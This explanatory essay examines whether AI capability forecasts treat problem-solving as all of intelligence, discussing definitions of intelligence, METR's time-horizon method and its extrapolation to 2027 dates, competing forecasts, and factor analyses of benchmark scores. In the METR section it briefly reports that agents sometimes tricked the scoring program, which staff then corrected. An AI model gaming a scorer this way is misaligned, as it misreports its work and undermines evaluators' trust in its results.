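# Do AI capability forecasts err by treating problem-solving as the whole of intelligence?

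## What does it mean to treat intelligence as problem-solving?

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters mostly start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. They plot the scores, or the length of task that a model can complete, and extend the curve to estimate when models will reach a level that seems high enough to be transformative. Critics object that a benchmark can only include tasks that someone has managed to write down and score, and that much of human ability isn't like that. If they are right, forecasters are mistaking skill at set problems for intelligence in general. That could lead them to misjudge what AI will be able to do. Even if they predict its abilities correctly, they could still misjudge how those abilities will affect the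 economy.

In 2026 OpenAI's models proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in finite time under an outside force. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the proof alongside an AI-driven translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. Suppose somebody puts the same models in charge of a small shop, and they overstock things nobody buys, give a discount to anyone who asks, and lose track of what a supplier promised the week before. We would need evidence to know how often real systems fail like this. But if they can, the proof was poor evidence of how well the models would run a shop.

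The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a broader version of this criticism in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Mitchell writes that most people in AI have treated bodies, drives of one's own and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence, and that the success of models trained on language has encouraged this view. Mitchell grants that language, in the quantities developers now use, carries an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. The criticism is based on how AI models fail. They often lack skills similar to the ones they have, whereas one skill often predicts similar skills in people. "Jagged" has become the standard word for this unevenness.

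### From search to a formula

The problem-solving view holds that intelligence is the ability to find solutions to given problems or reach given goals. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research, defined it precisely in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess, the test is checkmate, which is easy to recognise. But nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try out moves and judge them by rough and often mistaken measures. Newell and Simon described the player as searching a problem space, which is a set of possible situations, including the start and the goal, with operations that turn one situation into another. Neither people nor computers can search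 the whole of a large space, so success depends on the order in which they try things. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

Somebody has to supply the test and the problem space before problem-solving can start. Newell and Simon acknowledged that how a system builds a problem space for a concrete situation was still very much on the frontier of research. They also noted that the field had begun with easy, well-structured cases, such as puzzles, games and scheduling. A checkable task, meaning one whose result a computer can quickly mark right or wrong, is a problem in their sense with the test already supplied. A mathematical proof in a form that software can check is about as clear an example as exists. The shop is a less clear example, because profit is a test of sorts but arrives late and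 depends partly on luck.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine at all. They worked from existing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, some 70 of them by the count in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By "agent" they meant anything that perceives and acts, including a person pressing buttons. (In current usage the word mostly means an AI model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task.) Their formula is

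$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is an environment. It takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward, where a reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing.
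- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $E$ is the set of all such environments that are computable, roughly those that a computer could simulate.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth.

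In one example environment, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. An agent scores well on the whole formula by finding good policies like these across very many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless at everything except chess. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher.

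The definition covers more than puzzles, since $E$ includes any shop that a computer could simulate, along with its customers. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, point out that $E$ also includes environments that change over time and every computable task that requires cooperation. The definition therefore covers social and physical skill. But nobody can run it as a test, because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Researchers run benchmarks instead, which omit these skills because they cover only a small, convenient part of $E$. Benchmarks can also mislead about the part they do cover. Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but turned out to rely on whether the picture included a ruler.

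The definition does have gaps, though. The environment supplies the rewards, so the agent never has to decide what is worth wanting. The definition also gives simpler tasks more weight, and simplicity has little to do with how much a task matters to anyone. Describing a shop and its customers presumably takes a long program, so an agent could fail at retail altogether with little effect on its score. Genewein and colleagues allow that one could restrict the sum to tasks of human interest, but a strict cut-off would remove many of the theory's mathematical guarantees. When they discuss the future of real systems, they use a narrower concept, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system at the level of the median human on most "cognitive" tasks. They leave predictions about robotics out of scope.

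### Skill, situation and bodies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that following rules and weighing options was mostly what learners do. His *Intelligence without representation* (2002) traces a learner through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at ten miles an hour because the instructor gave that rule. An advanced beginner listens to the engine, whose sound can't quite be put into words. A competent driver has to choose a plan and worries about the choice. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend but must still decide whether to brake, while an expert simply slows down. Dreyfus found the same progression in chess, where grandmasters can play a move every five to ten seconds without serious loss of quality. On his account, experts neither search nor consult an inner model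 of the world. They have learned to tell apart a great many situations (roughly 50,000 types of position, by one estimate for chess masters), and each triggers its own response.

That was a serious objection to programs made of rules and symbols. Dreyfus acknowledged that it is weaker against neural networks, which store past experience as changed connection strengths, much as the account of skill requires. He still doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a network that picks up on different similarities from the ones people notice will not learn human skills. Dreyfus had argued since the 1970s that computers cannot be intelligent because they lack bodies. Much of the disagreement between Mitchell and more optimistic researchers is about whether a vast quantity of human writing can supply the right similarities to a system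 without a body.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued against the idea that people act by carrying out plans. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) opens with two navigators. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The Trukese navigator, from the Pacific islands now called Chuuk, has a destination but no course, and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his route. Suchman claimed that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. A plan is like a map. Suchman notes that a mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller will also see the terrain.

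Suchman's evidence came from studying people as they tried to use a photocopier with a computerised "expert" helper, which researchers at Xerox had designed on the assumption that users follow plans. She found that the helper registered only those actions that changed the state of the machine. Two decades later, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman judged that the argument held equally well for newer systems. Present-day agents have access to more than the helper did, since they can open files, run programs and check the results. But they are still limited to what reaches them through software, which in many workplaces is a small share of what goes on.

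Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had similar worries and argued around 1990 that AI research should rest on mobile robots. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering about, that tied sensing directly to movement with no central model of the world. A reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that researchers could study complete agents in real environments without robotic hardware, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and cheaper to experiment in. AI development has largely followed this software-based approach. The reply is convincing about where researchers can study intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that an agent good at working with databases will be any good at stacking shelves.

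Psychologists' dominant theory of intelligence, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, is based on test results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes its three layers, with one general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement and motor skill. The theory gives both sides some support. The broad abilities are distinct, as the critics would expect, but the theory includes a general factor because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others.

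### Two ways of dividing intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. The accompanying test, ARC, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids, each with its own hidden rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. Legg and Hutter had come close to this position, writing that dealing with a hard problem at once is a matter of experience and that intelligence seems to lie in learning as fast as the problem allows. Chollet's account changes what a score should measure, but it still measures intelligence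 through set problems with right answers.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) followed psychologists' approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and they divide that thinking into ten abilities worth 10% each. For each ability, they describe tasks that anyone can give a model, many of them adapted from tests for people. In October 2025 they scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

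| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

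Much stronger models have come out since, so the totals are of historical interest. The pattern of scores across abilities matters more, especially the zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers compensate for this gap by feeding models very long inputs, which fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated context. They also warn that their total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a disabling form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* raises the same concern, arguing that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. The choice of average matters a great deal, since GPT-5 would get zero if one multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead of adding them.

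Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure an AI's mind, not its sensors and limbs. They include parts of social skill under other headings: cognitive empathy under common sense, which is worth 2% of the total, reading emotions in faces under describing images, and working out what others believe under reasoning. No item tests persuasion, negotiation, teamwork or keeping up a relationship for months. They also leave out the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and say that their score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether doing well when prompted is enough. A shopkeeper, for example, has to notice without prompting that stock is running low.

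### What the shop needs

Physical competence is skill at perceiving, moving and handling things in the physical world, such as unpacking a delivery without bruising the fruit. Deciding which crate to open first is ordinary problem-solving, but gripping the fruit is a different kind of skill. People do it without thought, yet engineers have found it very hard to reproduce, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox.

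Social competence is skill at understanding, persuading, negotiating and working with others, including over long periods. A benchmark can test a single round of haggling because it ends in a price, but a test that runs in an afternoon can't measure how well someone keeps a supplier's goodwill over two years.

A shopkeeper also knows that the Friday van is always late and that the man who buys on credit pays what he owes. Situated competence is the use of such unwritten knowledge to act well in a particular workplace or setting. Once somebody has written the facts down, applying them is a problem like any other. Most of the difficulty lies in finding out which facts matter and remembering them, and a system with the zero score for memory storage would struggle to remember them.

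Judgement means choosing what is worth doing, and telling good work from bad, without quick feedback. Newell and Simon's solver also has to choose its next step wisely, but it has a test that its solution must pass. A year's takings might settle whether the shop should stop selling bread, but by then the street may have changed. Mathematicians also use judgement when they decide which theorems are worth proving, so it isn't limited to running shops or to people skills.

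### What critics might be claiming

The claim that forecasts leave these abilities out could mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The critics' boldest claim is that the missing abilities will not improve along with the measured ones. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. This claim would be weaker if successive general-purpose models got better at negotiating or running shops as their benchmark scores rose, without special training for those tasks. If each ability needed its own data and engineering, the critics would be right that skill doesn't carry over. Developers might pay for that engineering anyway, and the forecast could then come true for reasons the forecaster didn't give.

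A milder claim is that the missing abilities will improve, but later. Hendrycks and colleagues took roughly this position on memory and several other barriers, which they said made a score of 100% unlikely within a year. One could test the claim by comparing the dates at which models reach human level on measured and unmeasured abilities, using tasks that people find about equally demanding. Dates close together would refute it. A steady lag of known length would do little harm to forecasts, since forecasters could add it on, but a growing lag would do much more.

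Both of those claims are about what AI will be able to do. Someone could accept the forecasters' dates for every ability on their charts and still expect modest effects because of a bottleneck, an input whose shortage limits the result however plentiful the other inputs are. If AI does a shop's accounts, ordering and advertising for almost nothing but a person still has to fill the shelves, the shop can sell no more than that person can put out. Genewein and colleagues accept that tasks which still need humans would become economic bottlenecks, but add that this would increase the pressure to automate them. Mitchell reports a related view of AI as a "normal technology", whose effects will be large but gradual, like those of the printing press. Big gains in output or in the pace of research where people still do the lagging tasks would count against the bottleneck claim, as would firms finding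 ways to reorganise work so that they need less of the scarce ability. Higher benchmark scores would not count against it, because the claim already allows for them.

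## How do forecasters turn test scores into dates?

Most benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. Once a model gets everything right, its score doesn't show how much harder a test it could have passed. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. It has no upper limit, and anyone can compare it with a working day or month. A capability index, which is a single estimate of general ability based on many benchmarks, has no such everyday meaning.

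Forecasters rely heavily on time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI 2027 team, which wrote a widely read scenario of rapid progress, called METR's time-horizon test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The original 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and by January 2026 METR had 228. The tasks range from looking up a fact to jobs that take a person about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so all are checkable.

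METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four people typically try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

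Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, correct those scores, and fit this curve to the agent's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(b(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $t$ is the time that the task takes a skilled person.
- $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero, and the logistic of zero is one half.
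- $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If $b = 1$ and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are $h/t$. An agent with a four-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task (odds of 1 to 4). METR picks the $h$ and $b$ that best match each agent's record.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that can differ a great deal. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

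Finally, forecasters plot the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which assumes that time horizons double at regular intervals. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. The trend since then looks faster, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

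### From 27 hours to a working month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. With a current time horizon $h$, a target $H$ and a doubling time $D$,

$$\text{time needed} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine and a half months, so the forecast is early September 2027.

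The forecast date depends on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it reported doubling times for several periods (METR, 2026), and each leads to a different date from the same starting point.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, revised tasks | Mid-July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | Early September 2027 |
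| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised tasks | End of October 2027 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | Mid-April 2028 |

METR's original extrapolation gave a date of 2030. Even the slowest rate in the table now gives a date about two years earlier, because models have since improved faster than that rate. A longer target, such as a working year of about 2,000 hours, would add 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the current pace.

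Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, followed the same steps in January 2026. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster than that trend. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January estimate was much too low. METR's November update gave 27 hours, only a little above that estimate, though METR was using different tasks by then.

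For the September 2027 date to be right, all of the following have to hold:

- The 27 hours is roughly correct, including the human times behind it.
- The starting point and the doubling time are on the same scale, even though METR has changed its tasks.
- Difficulty for AI keeps rising with length in the same way on tasks longer than any in the current set.
- Time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until next autumn, which means that the money, chips and new ideas behind the trend keep arriving at a similar pace.
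- There are month-long tasks of the kind METR uses, which one agent can do alone from written instructions and a program can score.
- A 50% success rate is high enough for whatever the forecaster expects to follow.

Concluding that AI will then be able to do a month of *any* desk job also requires assuming that time horizons in other fields keep up with those in software. Forecasting employment or growth requires a theory of bottlenecks as well.

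### How far to trust the time horizons

A main author on the 2025 paper listed its limitations in a note that METR published in January 2026. The error bars are wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20, and the author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Part of the uncertainty comes from long tasks. In the revised set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

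Errors like these change the forecast date less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. At the current pace, that would move the September 2027 date by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The main exception is a bias ErnestScribbler could not test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

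Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem that is more serious for long extrapolations. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the curve from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason in advance to expect tasks beyond the present 30 hours to follow the old pattern. Models could get from 30 hours to 167 in one or two releases if difficulty hardly rises over that range, but nine and a half months is much too short if it rises steeply.

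METR's author points out that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long jobs involve collaboration. No task involves back-and-forth between the agent and a person. It is therefore unclear what a three-year time horizon would mean, because the agent might need as much feedback from a manager as an employee gets, or none. The people METR times are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a freelancer two hours on the first day, and it may take much less time for someone who knows the code. In the terms of this debate, METR's tasks leave out social competence and most of situated competence by design.

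METR's author writes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, well above the 50% used to define the time horizon, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. With $b = 1$ in the formula above, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about 33 minutes. The 33-minute figure is only an illustration. The author estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, far more than METR has. The author also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double how much work one can hand over, since a better agent may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

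AI performance in ordinary work appears to be well below the extrapolated figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared those figures with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. Naam obtained the extrapolated values by converting scores on a capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, far more than the uncertainty in METR's human times could explain.

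Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress has sped up on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train by trial and error in these fields because a computer can check the answers. METR's author argues that developers could also train on any task a program can score, so it is hard to build such a test without overestimating real-world performance. A doubling time of 3.6 months may partly reflect which skills are easiest to train.

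### Is the growth about to level off?

Growth that eventually levels off can look exponential for years, because an S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential before becoming roughly straight and then flattening. METR tried fitting an S-curve but rejected it because it saw no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagreed. They took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

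$$h(d) = \gamma \cdot \text{logistic}(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the speed and timing of the rise. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway up, and they dated that to 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise exactly that error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Squared errors in the raw figures depend almost entirely on the last few models, whose time horizons dwarf the early ones, and an S-curve has an extra parameter with which to follow them.

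Models have since passed the level at which this curve would flatten. At the time, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve that reaches its halfway point between those two models would level off at about four hours, or five and a half on METR's revised tasks. Models reached about 12 hours in February 2026 and 27 by November.

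In a second model, Ge and colleagues treated an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies, each following its own S-curve: the underlying language model, and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. They showed mathematically that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, and then flattens. In their fit, the language model passed that point in November 2024 and reasoning training would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November figures show no such levelling. But Ge and colleagues said that the plateau follows from assuming no further breakthroughs, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a forecast of their own. They seem right about that fragility, because METR's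 straight line doesn't represent what causes progress. Anyone extending it is assuming that reasoning training still has room to improve or that something else will take over in time.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to improve forecasts by tying the trend to its causes, such as the amount of computation used in training, but concluded that too little data is public. Of 62 AI systems released up to August 2026, 43 had an estimate of training computation and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. The companies behind the leading closed models mostly don't publish how much computation they use, and the models that anyone can download, for which estimates exist, had no METR measurements. Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods, so forecasters can't tell how much growth in time horizons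 would slow if spending slowed.

Costa also compared seven models on the old and revised versions of METR's tasks. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That fits METR's finding that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed the tasks. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of tasks. Of the 71 numerical results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR, so those 52 share any biases in METR's tasks and do not confirm one another.

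The audit has weaknesses, most of which Costa admits. The 62 systems were chosen partly to link computation with METR's results, so METR's 73% share describes that selection and not the whole field. Seven models are also a small sample for comparing two versions of a test, and private company data could fill some of the gaps. But these weaknesses don't improve the public record, and outsiders have to work with the results in it.

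### Forecasts that do not start from test scores

Before time horizons existed, Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. Cotra used biology to set lower and upper bounds on the computation. A human brain performs perhaps $10^{15}$ operations a second, and thirty years is about $10^{9}$ seconds, so a brain performs around $10^{24}$ operations in that time. Evolution may have taken $10^{41}$, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Google had passed the lower figure by 2022 without producing transformative AI, and the higher one is far out of reach.

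Cotra gave most weight to estimates between those extremes, based on how much training a neural network of roughly brain-like size would need. These estimates are higher when it takes more experience to find out whether a change has improved the model. A model learning to predict the next word gets that feedback at once, while one learning to run a company may wait months. Cotra combined the estimates with projections of cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets to get a median date of about 2050, then moved it to about 2040 in 2022. The method doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test tasks, but its inputs are uncertain by many powers of ten.

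Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in March 2025 that forecasters should start from how difficult tasks are rather than from what current models can do. This approach makes forecasters consider the hard parts of a job even if no benchmark includes them. But people are poor judges of which tasks are hard for machines, while forecasters who extrapolate a trend can at least correct it when the next model comes out.

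The charge that forecasters mistake problem-solving for the whole of intelligence applies to some of these methods more than others. It hardly applies to Erdil's approach, which requires a forecaster to ask about physical and social work directly. It applies only partly to biological anchors, because brains do everything that critics say benchmarks omit, and because slow feedback, the main obstacle to learning judgement, increases the computation that training requires in Cotra's calculation. But Cotra's target was a program that could do enough intellectual labour to transform the economy by itself. A critic who thinks physical work will be the bottleneck would reject that target however well Cotra had estimated the computation.

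Trend extrapolation is more open to the charge of treating problem-solving as the whole of intelligence, and so is the S-curve, which Ge and colleagues fitted to the same software tasks. A forecast that AI will do month-long, checkable software tasks by September 2027 could be wrong for many reasons, but ignoring social competence isn't one of them, because the forecast covers only those tasks. The charge applies when someone reads the same date as the arrival of AI that can do a month of a manager's or a nurse's work. METR itself expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

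## Do AI abilities rise together, as a single measure assumes?

A forecaster who extends a prediction about software to nursing needs some reason to think that other abilities will keep pace. Benchmark scores seem to provide one, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. For this reason, Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single capability index. Progress in software is a fair guide to progress elsewhere if one underlying ability produces all the scores. Otherwise, the index is only a convenient average of the abilities people happened to test.

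### From many scores to one number

No model has taken every benchmark, and the older benchmarks are too easy for new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$.
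- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a computer searched for the values that fitted best. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, where zero is the difficulty of an old test of common-sense language puzzles. Take two made-up benchmarks, an easier one with difficulty 1.5 and slope 2, and a harder one with difficulty 2.8 and slope 4. The formula gives these scores:

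| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (capability 1.60) | 55% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (capability 2.65) | 91% | 35% |

Suppose a third model has taken only the easier test and scored 75%. That score implies a capability of about 2.05, so the model should score about 5% on the harder test. This prediction assumes that the model has the usual mix of skills. If its developer trained it mainly on the kind of question in the harder test, it could do far better.

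Epoch AI publishes an index that uses this method, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch compares the index to an IQ score, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses that comparison as an objection, because the spacing of IQ points comes from modelling assumptions. Going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100, so a straight line on the index doesn't show that ability is growing steadily.

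Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula still accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding test but fell short on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

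### One factor or several?

Psychologists typically use factor analysis to check whether one number is enough to summarize performance on many tests. It estimates a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between the tests. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. With ten tests, the first factor would explain about 10% of the variation if the tests were unrelated, and all of it if one number per model were enough to reproduce every score.

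Several researchers have applied these methods to language models and found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac had the largest sample, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI reanalysed the data behind the index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Krakauer collected published scores for models released up to December 2025 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

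| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because scores on a few similar tests will have more in common than scores on a large and varied set. Krakauer's five tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and short programming problems, all in text.

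The variation left over after the first factor is small but not random. In Epoch's analysis, the second component was high for models good at long tasks with tools and at operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The analyst showed the list of tests to a colleague, who said "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models. Epoch called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic is known to have concentrated on.

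Studies disagree about whether a single factor underlies AI abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors across 29 models and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, but AI researchers have no equivalent set.

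Krakauer also reported that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If so, newer models would be more specialised than older ones, and forecasts based on a single index would be less reliable. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then. When every model scores about 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests and so makes the general factor look weaker.

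### Why do the scores go together?

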